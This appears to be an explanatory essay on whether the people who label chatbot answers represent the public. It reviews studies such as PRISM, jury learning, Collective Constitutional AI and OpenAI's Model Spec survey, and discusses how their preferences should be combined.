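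*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the source of a useful experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Up to four of 21 models replied to each participant's opening message, and the participant scored every reply. Participants sometimes scored the same answer inconsistently.

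The researchers then imagined that a small group had the power to choose one model for everybody:

1. They drew a group from the US sample, such as 100 people at random or 100 men.
2. They found the model that this group had rated highest on average.
3. They checked how the whole US sample, or one part of it, had rated that model.
4. They repeated this with many new groups and compared the results.

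Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also chose worse models for the population than mixed groups of 100 did. For any target average rating, the mixed groups were at least as likely to reach it. This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, since even a tiny advantage could meet this condition.

Surprisingly, groups of 100 white people did slightly better for the US population as a whole than mixed groups, but worse for people who weren't white. An average can hide a loss like this. Suppose 80% of people rate model X at 75 and model Y at 70, while the other 20% rate X at 55 and Y at 70. X has the higher average, 71 against 70, even though the minority rates it 15 points lower than Y.

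Even the most popular model in the US won only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model in most cases. Some of the variation in their choices comes from the questions they asked and from their own inconsistency, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how far Americans' values differ.

The experiment also has people choose among finished models, whereas annotators influence how a model develops. If a developer trained a separate chatbot on each group's labels, the chatbots might differ less than the 21 models in PRISM, because all the groups want accurate and fluent answers. They might instead differ more if training exaggerated each group's majority view.

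### Which groups differ, and by how much?

Several larger studies compare groups directly. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and the UK each talked to two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 15,000 people for Meta, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts.

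Two other studies examine people's views of chatbots in general. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the qualities people request, and *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) covers public enthusiasm and concern.

| People compared | What researchers measured | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age groups, US and UK | Average change in a model's rank out of 28 | 2.8 places | Petrova and colleagues |
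| Political groups, US and UK | The same | 1.5 places | Petrova and colleagues |
| Ethnic groups, US and UK | The same | 1.3 places | Petrova and colleagues |
| Americans and Indians | How often they chose the model's ordinary answer | 61% and 35% | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| Men and women | Requests for helpfulness, friendship and love | Men made fewer (regression coefficient −0.125) | *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* |
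| Men and women, UK | Odds of being concerned about risks | 29% lower for men | *Large Language Models in the UK* |
| Regular users and others, UK | Odds of being enthusiastic about benefits | 6.8 times higher for regular users | *Large Language Models in the UK* |

Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so their ranks would move somewhat even between two random groups. Chance could therefore account for part of the 2.8-place change, and the smaller figures for politics and ethnicity are hard to interpret. Some individual models moved further. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among people of 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, led among the older groups in both countries. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits participants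 for studies like this one, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* compared men with women, which the other study didn't, and found that gender, education and cultural region predicted people's requests more consistently than age did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because people of different ages could ask for the same qualities and still disagree about which model has them.

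#### Differences between countries and within them

Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all four answers to each prompt. One was its normal answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for replies that expressed different values, then selected and labelled the results by hand. Most of these sets varied along one of two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from an emphasis on physical and economic security to an emphasis on self-expression.

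People within each country disagreed widely along both scales, but the five countries differed little from one another. The scales were designed to explain national differences on questions such as the importance of God or whether abortion can be justified. They explained little of the difference between countries when people judged travel tips or a wedding toast. A developer that replaced American annotators with Indian ones might therefore change the labels on answers about abortion far more than the labels on travel tips. It would also need many annotators from each country, because a few can't represent the range of views there.

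The apparent counterevidence, a 26-point gap in how often Americans and Indians chose Llama's ordinary answer, may have more to do with language and style than with values. The answers were first written in English, and half the Indian participants read them in Hindi. Llama's ordinary answers also came from a different instruction, so people may have liked or disliked their wording.

#### Users and everyone else

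The largest difference in the table is between people who regularly use language models and people who don't, with an odds ratio of 6.8 for enthusiasm about the benefits. At that ratio, if 30% of other people were enthusiastic, about 75% of regular users would be. Right-leaning respondents and men were also somewhat more enthusiastic and less concerned.

These attitudes to the technology may not affect which of two recipes someone prefers, but they suggest that developers who collect labels only from users would hear too little from people with reservations. People who don't use chatbots can still be affected by how chatbots behave, for instance if a colleague uses one to write about them.

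### Where do people disagree most?

People largely agree that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, and these three averaged between 86 and 89. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Groups also raised different subjects. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The researchers tested many such links, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Most weren't, so someone's background only weakly predicts what they will ask.

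People still disagreed when they asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. A group of only non-religious annotators could label answers to that question consistently and still miss what half of these participants wanted.

For safety, the main resource is DICES, a dataset in which large, varied groups rated the same chatbot conversations. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the dataset's five subjects as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. DICES has over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, or nearly 1,900 for each, because many people answered a series of questions about every conversation. Researchers can therefore see how groups disagree about one reply, which they can't do with a dataset that has a single label per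 comparison.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) warns that differences between raters may reflect sincere beliefs, but may also come from mistakes, a badly designed task or poor material. The dataset also contains few conversations, so if some of them happen to concern a subject that divides men and women, the two groups will seem further apart on safety than they generally are.

### A study that found little difference between groups

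In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found more consistency. They wrote 2,262 dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires. In one, a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. For each dilemma, ten people chose the better of two actions.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then calculated how often each group chose the action that showed empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotional control. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any of these traits. The biggest gap between raters in England and the US was four points, on emotional control. The researchers conclude that preferences were consistent across the groups they recorded.

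That is good evidence against large, general differences between these groups, such as women always advising more empathy. It is much weaker evidence that the groups would give the same labels, because the figures are averages over all the dilemmas. Suppose 80% of younger people and 40% of older people recommend the empathetic action in a quarrel with a parent, and the figures are reversed for a quarrel with a boss. Both groups would average 60% even though they disagree about both quarrels.

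This is hard to check with the study's data, because people under 35 supplied only 16% of the ratings, or one or two people per dilemma. Even in the averages, though, the youngest group chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41–42% for the older groups. This difference could be chance, since the study makes many comparisons and each person rated dozens of dilemmas, but "consistent" somewhat overstates the agreement between age groups.

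Most of the 550 raters were also from the US or the UK. The result may be somewhat reassuring for a developer that recruits only in those countries, at least for personal advice. The study doesn't show how people in Kenya or Indonesia would judge the same dilemmas.

### Do annotators see the questions people really ask?

How much groups appear to disagree depends on what researchers ask them about. PRISM set out to study disagreement, so it asked each participant for two ordinary conversations, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. As a result, 61% of the conversations began with a request to discuss values or controversy. When the same people described how they normally used language models, they most often mentioned getting an overview of a subject (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and programming (27%).

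Suppose two groups disagree on 40% of controversial prompts and 10% of ordinary ones. With PRISM's mix of prompts, they would disagree about 28% of the time. With the same opinions, they would disagree less than 12% of the time if only one prompt in 20 were controversial.

Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues could discuss anything. About 72% of their conversations were requests for information and 11% for personal advice, with health the most common subject. That may be closer to ordinary use, but people paid to have a conversation of at least three turns probably pick easy subjects. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of messages to ChatGPT, found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, with information accounting for only about a quarter of all conversations. The studies sort conversations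 differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that paid participants ask factual questions more often than ordinary users do and bring drafts that need work less often.

Nearly half of the InstructGPT prompts asked the model to generate text, and only about 8% were chat. The prompts came mostly from developers and other early customers, whereas by mid-2025 over 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. A reward model trained on the InstructGPT prompts would have had to extrapolate to predict how people like to be answered when they ask about a rash or an argument with their sister.

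This mismatch is easier to fix than an unrepresentative pool, because a developer with a popular chatbot can draw prompts from real conversations, as OpenAI does in Project Lily. But a sample that matches current use will underrepresent people who gave up on chatbots because the answers didn't help them. It will also contain few of the rare conversations, such as those about suicide, in which a bad answer does the most damage. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants called 65% of comparisons a tie when asked about trust, ethics and safety, possibly because ordinary conversations seldom test these qualities.

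### Do finished models share the public's opinions?

Another approach is to ask a finished chatbot the same questions as the public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put about 1,500 questions from US opinion surveys to nine language models. They found that the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Compared with models that had only learned to predict text, OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans.

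Santurkar and colleagues compared models with survey respondents, and didn't compare groups of annotators with each other. Petrova and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as direct evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their preferences.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of later training by comparing models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions and preferences. This training widened gaps in how well the models handled different English dialects and how closely they matched opinion in different countries, but also improved their performance in several languages.

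Later work mostly agrees that models lean left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews studies that found this using political questionnaires. It also describes an experiment in which Americans perceived a leftward slant in many models' answers and preferred more neutral ones. The experiment is better evidence of what the public wants than a questionnaire, because people judged the models' answers directly.

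A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers may not match the advice it gives. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their agreement with general statements, then gave them dilemmas based on the same statements. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Answers to opinion polls may have the same problem.

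#### Comparing advice and everyday answers

Comparing models' ordinary answers with people's choices avoids this problem. When at least eight in ten people agreed on a dilemma, even some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of cases. Everyone who considered the Iceland trip advised waiting, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking it.

The models tended to favour one action even when people were evenly divided. When researchers asked one model the same question repeatedly, over 91% of its answers favoured the same action on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, compared with an average of about 62% for ten coin tosses. The researchers had told the models to recommend one action, so they couldn't reply that it depends. Even so, people who ask a second chatbot for another opinion will often get the same answer.

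Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a similar uniformity in the values models express. They scored each person's choices and the answers of 21 models on the two scales described above. In English, the models clustered near the secular and self-expressive ends, and only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range or even closer to those ends.

The 41% figure probably understates the models' popularity. The researchers left every choice of Llama's ordinary answer out of people's scores, because including it would have given people two similar options on one side of the scale. But Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, so the main analysis omits most of their choices, including many that favoured a typical chatbot answer. When the researchers put those choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many in every country still leaned towards security.

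#### Why annotators may not be to blame

Suppose a chatbot's answers favor a carbon tax more strongly than the public does. Annotators may have rewarded that position, but the model may also have learned it from its pretraining text or from sample answers it was trained to imitate. Or the developer may have told annotators to prefer the view of most economists, in which case a representative pool of annotators who followed the guidelines would have produced the same result.

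The models' uniformity is a reason to look beyond any one company's annotators. If each model reflected the particular tastes of its company's annotators, we might expect the models to differ more. Their uniformity could also come from similar training text, similar guidelines, shared vendors or companies training models on one another's output.

A model's answers can also express different values in different languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The introduction emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and free access and saving time in Hindi. One likely reason is the text from which the model learned each language, though different annotators may also have worked on the two languages.

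Even Ryan, Held and Yang's comparison of models before and after training doesn't isolate the annotators' effect, because the training included guidelines and sample answers as well as labels. To isolate it, a developer would have to keep the model, prompts and guidelines the same and change only the annotators.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

So far, "what the public wants" has meant the answer people would pick. People may also need things they wouldn't pick, or that nobody offered them. Labels from a perfectly representative sample would still miss these needs.

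Annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. They give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular reply. If the model writes only secular replies, the labels will show only which secular reply people like best.

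The answers that labellers choose between often leave out particular values. When the models produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model for four answers reflecting "diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using either the usual answers or the more varied ones. Training on the usual answers barely changed the models. After training on the varied answers, the models expressed the intended values better than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. A judge model supplied the labels in both cases, so the improvement came from the wider range of answers and not from a change of labeller.

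Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. But the method varies only the text of an answer. Someone behind on rent may need an appointment with a debt adviser more than any chatbot answer, and comparing two budgeting plans would not reveal that.

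#### Harm that comes later

Kirk and colleagues point out that people may prefer what is bad for them, because they think too little about the future or lack relevant information. Their example is participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. Participants in PRISM showed this preference by giving lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to drop such reminders, whether or not they would help a lonely user.

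Lodoen and Orchard argue that a chatbot's fluent prose can, over time, come to seem like the correct way to write, and that students who rely on it may lose the ability to express ideas in their own words. They offer no data on whether this is happening. Preference labels couldn't show it either, because an annotator who compares two essays can judge which one reads better but can't see how well a student who relies on the chatbot writes a year later.

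#### Costs to other people

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for a convincing one-star review of the café across the road, where he has never eaten. He will prefer the more believable of two reviews, and so will an annotator who judges only whether the chatbot followed the request. The review harms the café's owner, who has no part in the comparison. Safety guidelines can forbid obvious cases like this one, which is a good reason to let them override preferences.

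Some downsides of an answer appear only when many people get it. In a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a manager whose team fears redundancies asks whether to admit that she is frightened too. Nine in ten participants advised her to hide it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 advised her to admit it. Either could be good advice for one manager. But if a chatbot gives a million managers the same advice, it could change how workplaces deal with bad news, and no annotator comparing two answers is asked whether that change would be good.

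This example also shows why the most popular answer isn't necessarily the one people need. The raters judged from the manager's side, but her team might be better off knowing how serious the situation is, so they can start looking for other jobs.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the goal. People may prefer one thing to another because it is kinder or more honest, for example, but a record of the choice leaves out the reason. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone may be unable to say how much honesty a given amount of comfort is worth, but a reward model has to score an honest answer and a comforting one on the same scale. Even perfectly consistent preferences may be cruel, because consistency doesn't limit what a person can want.

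They propose that developers align a chatbot with standards suited to its role, as we expect a doctor or a teacher to follow the standards of their profession. They think the people it affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, an assistant should refuse to write the fake review even if every annotator would have enjoyed reading it, because a good assistant doesn't help its employer cheat the neighbours.

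The best reply is that standards don't remove the need for preferences. Somebody has to decide what makes a good assistant, and the public has a say only if people express what they want by voting, bargaining or answering questions. Otherwise, a standard reflects only the preferences of whoever wrote it. Experts and companies have often been wrong about what is good for other people, and a user who wants a blunt answer about her illness may be right to resent a chatbot that withholds it to protect her. A defender of preferences could add that the failures described above come from bad measurement, and that if annotators had better options, more information and time to see the consequences, their choices would be a much better guide to people's needs.

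This reply is convincing about a user's own life, which she usually knows better than the developer does. It works less well for the café, because better information wouldn't give the restaurant owner a reason to care about his rival. It also helps little with current labels, which annotators produce in minutes from a few answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject preferences as evidence, so a developer could accept much of both arguments. The developer could use labels to learn which explanation of a diagnosis patients find clearer, and an agreed standard to decide whether the chatbot may leave out the bad news.

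Developers already combine standards and preferences in a way, since their guidelines set the standards and annotators' preferences fill the gaps. The companies have mostly written those standards themselves, although OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec.

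## What would let the labels speak for the public?

Hiring a wider range of annotators helps only if the developer wants them to speak for other people, and on many projects the developer doesn't want that. Coyne names three roles that annotators can have. They can extend the developer's judgement (extension), give the developer evidence about facts or a community's views (evidence), or decide a matter with an authority that the developer accepts even if it disagrees (authority).

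Coyne thinks annotators can have authority over what a chatbot does only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Suppose 60% of a panel with this authority want a chatbot to leave out slurs when it quotes song lyrics. The chatbot then leaves them out, whereas if the panel only gives evidence, the developer learns how people feel and may still allow the slurs.

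Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the developer's own | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | One verdict is usually enough |
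| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Don't use agreement as a test | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be allowed to say this? | Don't use agreement as a test | Use a rule people can accept as fair, such as a majority vote |

### Why screening defeats representation

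A developer that picks annotators for agreeing with its staff can't claim that those annotators represent the public. Suppose six in ten people agree with the developer's researchers on 85% of questions, and the other four in ten agree on 65%. The developer sets a 20-question test and hires anyone who agrees with the researchers on at least 15. About 93% of the first group pass, but only about 25% of the second, so the second group makes up 40% of the applicants but only about 15% of the people hired.

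Coaching annotators after recruitment can remove some of the remaining differences between them. Coyne calls it misattribution if the developer still describes the labels as the public's view. He warns that this can make the annotators seem responsible for a harmful answer, although the developer controlled the result.

A more representative group of annotators wouldn't make the labels record the public's preferences if the annotators' job is to apply company policy. A Kenyan and a Finn who have learned the same policy well should give the same label, and replacing one with the other wouldn't give either country a say in the policy. A varied team might still notice harms that the policy's writers missed, but its members would then be providing evidence rather than representing the public.

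### Do InstructGPT and Anthropic's data fit the scheme?

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, with good grounds. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" as researchers, and their screening tests rewarded candidates who agreed with them. Coyne considers one part of the screening inconsistent with extension. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which suggests that it wanted evidence from them.

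That criticism seems too strong, because Coyne himself allows that a developer may want to track something outside the company. OpenAI wanted answers that didn't offend people its researchers knew little about, so recruiting annotators who knew more was a sensible way to carry out its wishes. OpenAI also told contractors to infer what the user wanted, so their labels were partly evidence about users. Agreement with researchers was a good test of that evidence only if the researchers understood the users well.

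Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 data as evidence because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful", chose them for the quality of their conversations and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. The data fits that category only loosely. The workers picked the replies they preferred in their own conversations, so the labels are good evidence of what those workers liked. It is unclear what else they are evidence of, because writing well doesn't make someone an expert on harm, and nobody chose the workers to represent a community.

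### Recruiting a representative panel

The most direct remedy is to recruit a panel that resembles the public, as Kirk and colleagues did for parts of PRISM. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about three percentage points. But a group that makes up 5% of the public would have only about 50 members on the panel, giving it a margin of 14 points. The developer can cut that margin to five points by recruiting 350 more people from the group, then give each of the group's answers less weight so that the group still counts for 5% of the overall result.

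Cost is a serious objection to having every panel member judge every comparison. If there were 30,000 comparisons, each took a minute, and judges earned $15.50 an hour, the California minimum wage in 2023, a panel of 1,000 would cost $7.75 million, before recruitment and checks. Having ten members judge each comparison would reduce that to $77,500. Those ten might not be typical of the public, but every part of the panel would have its share of influence across the whole dataset.

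Another objection is that untrained people give poor labels. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked members of the US public to propose rules for a chatbot. In pilots, participants who saw no examples were often confused and made suggestions unrelated to the task. The researchers solved this by supplying examples, but they also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. They note that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so a filter like this could leave out a large part of the public.

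A developer can teach panellists how a chatbot works, and check that they answer carefully, without influencing which answers they prefer. Besides repeating questions, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording them and varying the order of the answers, then excluding or giving less weight to responses that show no real preference. They point out that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". A "no preference" button is probably better than removing inconsistent people, because a panel stops being representative if the people who remain have different views from those removed.

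### Choosing a jury after the labels are in

A developer can change how much influence existing annotators have instead of recruiting a new panel. Gordon, Patel and colleagues tried this in *Jury Learning* (2022), using a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their race, gender and politics.

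The method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.
2. The person building the system fills 12 seats on a jury by describing the people who should sit in them, for example three Black women and two conservatives.
3. A program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of those averages is the verdict, and a score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

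The allocation of seats can decide the result. Suppose a comment mocks a religious minority, and the model predicts a rating of 2 from each juror in that minority and 0.5 from everyone else. If the minority has two of the 12 seats, the jury's average is 0.75, and the comment counts as acceptable. If it has four, the average is 1, and the comment counts as toxic. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, so the builder can see how much the verdict depends on her allocation of seats.

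The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual records had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using each person's ratings of other comments. This is a good reason not to treat one member of a group as a substitute for another.

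Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the results for 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original data, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. The researchers attribute this difference to the new juries, but the two systems also predict ratings in different ways. To separate the causes, they would have to compare these verdicts with those of a jury with the same make-up as the original annotators.

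Coyne treats jury learning as an example of authority, but it doesn't meet his conditions. The builder picks the jury, which needn't be random or representative, and she can change it if she dislikes a verdict. A model predicts the jurors' ratings, so they never see or discuss the new comment. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a builder could choose racist jurors or use the jury to avoid blame, and they recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. This would make the builder's choice easier to challenge, but she would still choose the jury.

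Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxic comments. A developer that recorded who supplied each preference label could apply the method to those labels, but would need annotators' consent to store personal details such as religion or sexuality.

### Can a reward model protect a minority?

A developer can keep more of the disagreement in its labels by training on the percentage of people who preferred each answer instead of the majority vote, or by using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. But the chatbot still has to choose a response, and if the developer trains it only to get the highest average score, the minority can lose its influence at that stage.

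Some methods change the goal of training instead. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. This can protect a minority that strongly dislikes an answer with a high average rating.

A strict version of this rule can give a tiny group too much power. If 1% of people rate answer X at 55 out of 100 and answer Y at 56, and everyone else rates X at 90 and Y at 60, the rule picks Y. Small groups also produce the least reliable averages, so the group that looks worst served may just have had an unlucky sample. Somebody also has to decide which groups count, and a rule that protects age groups won't necessarily protect people with a disability.

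No method of combining preferences can avoid every problem like this. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a chatbot asked a political question should summarise both sides, give its own view or decline to answer. A third of the panel ranks the options in that order. Another third ranks a view first and a summary last, because they think a summary would treat a bad argument as respectable. The last third wants the chatbot to decline, with a summary as second choice.

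| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Summary or view | Two-thirds prefer the summary |
| View or no answer | Two-thirds prefer a view |
| No answer or summary | Two-thirds prefer no answer |

The majority's preferences can be circular even when each panellist's are consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would want, such as not letting one person dictate the result. A developer therefore has good reason to publish its rule before the vote and explain whom it favours. Leaving the public out wouldn't solve the problem, because a committee of the developer's staff would face it too.

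### Letting the public write the principles

Panellists can also write rules for a model to apply, instead of comparing answers themselves. Huang and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with 1,002 US adults. They chose the sample to match the population on age, gender, income and location, but couldn't match it on race because their recruitment company didn't track it.

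Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests a model couldn't carry out, 275 statements remained.

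A program then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002, so the exact numbers need some caution.) The score for each statement was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

Only statements that scored at least about 0.723 got in. If 86% of each group agreed, the score was 0.74 and the statement passed. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B agreed, the score was 0.67 and the statement failed, even though about 86% of all participants supported it. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude, so it had no moral significance.

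*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly answers that objection, because a large group can't simply outvote the other. But it protects only the two groups that the program found in the votes. If a rule seriously harmed the 5% of participants with a certain disability, and they were spread evenly across both groups, the rule could still score 0.90 with everyone else's support. The people most affected by a rule need their own place in the process, and grouping participants by voting patterns won't necessarily give them one.

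#### What happened when Anthropic trained a model on them

The researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models the same way, except that one used the public's principles and the other Anthropic's.

The two sets shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it shouldn't.

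| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, as in chess. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, but it appears to slightly favor Anthropic's version. The public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

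The public's version also matched US political opinion less well, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give opinions, which may be what participants wanted when they asked for impartiality. So a developer can't judge the public's influence on a chatbot by checking whether its answers match voters' opinions.

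The experiment is encouraging because public principles did little damage to the model's abilities. It is weaker evidence that the public controlled the model. Both versions learned helpfulness from the same human labels, and the effect of the principles depended on how a model applied them. Nobody measured whether the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) found in this kind of research more generally. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so when two principles conflicted, the result depended on the model.

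The high level of agreement may be partly due to vague wording. Nearly everyone can support an unbiased chatbot, including people who would disagree about whether a particular answer is biased. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the principles are still easier to examine than thousands of private choices by crowdworkers. But people need to see the principles applied before they can know what they have agreed to.

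### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's researchers avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about specific answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes their survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. The company had already run pilot studies of a similar size, but acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that they didn't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

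Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. Three of the answers were meant to represent different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then gave its Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers.

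People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The biggest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI took the 80% as a sign that people largely agreed with its Model Spec. But the model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it might often have agreed with people even without the document. OpenAI could have tested this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and comparing the results.

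OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

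The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. According to summaries by LLMBase and in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the company changed its rule on political content for broad audiences but didn't adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for caution about tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no reason to consider what might happen if someone used the chatbot to produce millions of personalised messages.

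In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about their preferences but had no authority. OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied the answers, interpreted the disagreements and decided which changes to accept. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The company acknowledges most of these limits, and also that the survey excluded people who couldn't read English. The survey is useful as consultation, but OpenAI can't cite it as the public's consent to the Model Spec.

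OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company is still investing in public input of this kind. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version, so the decision stays inside the company.

### The case for openly following company rules

Developers have a serious argument for keeping that decision. OpenAI contends that making a model more intelligent won't settle which values it should favour when people disagree, so somebody has to choose and write the choice down. If the rules are public, users can tell whether an answer they dislike is a mistake or a policy, and critics can object to the policy. The company also has to revise the text openly when it changes the policy.

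Company rules also make responsibility clearer. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the developer can't blame a panel that nobody can identify. Coyne accepts this argument and adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product speaks, particularly on matters of style. Style questions, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited, don't need a national vote.

Users can also change many of the defaults. If a user can ask for shorter answers or a blunter tone, the developer doesn't need to find out what the public prefers on either. But defaults matter because many people never change them. Chatbots also affect people who don't control them. For example, a job applicant can't adjust the chatbot an employer uses to assess her or switch to another one.

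This argument works best for rules that are easy to state and mostly affect the user. It is less convincing for political and moral questions on which a few companies influence the answers millions of people read. Publishing a rule lets people criticise it, but doesn't give them power to change it.

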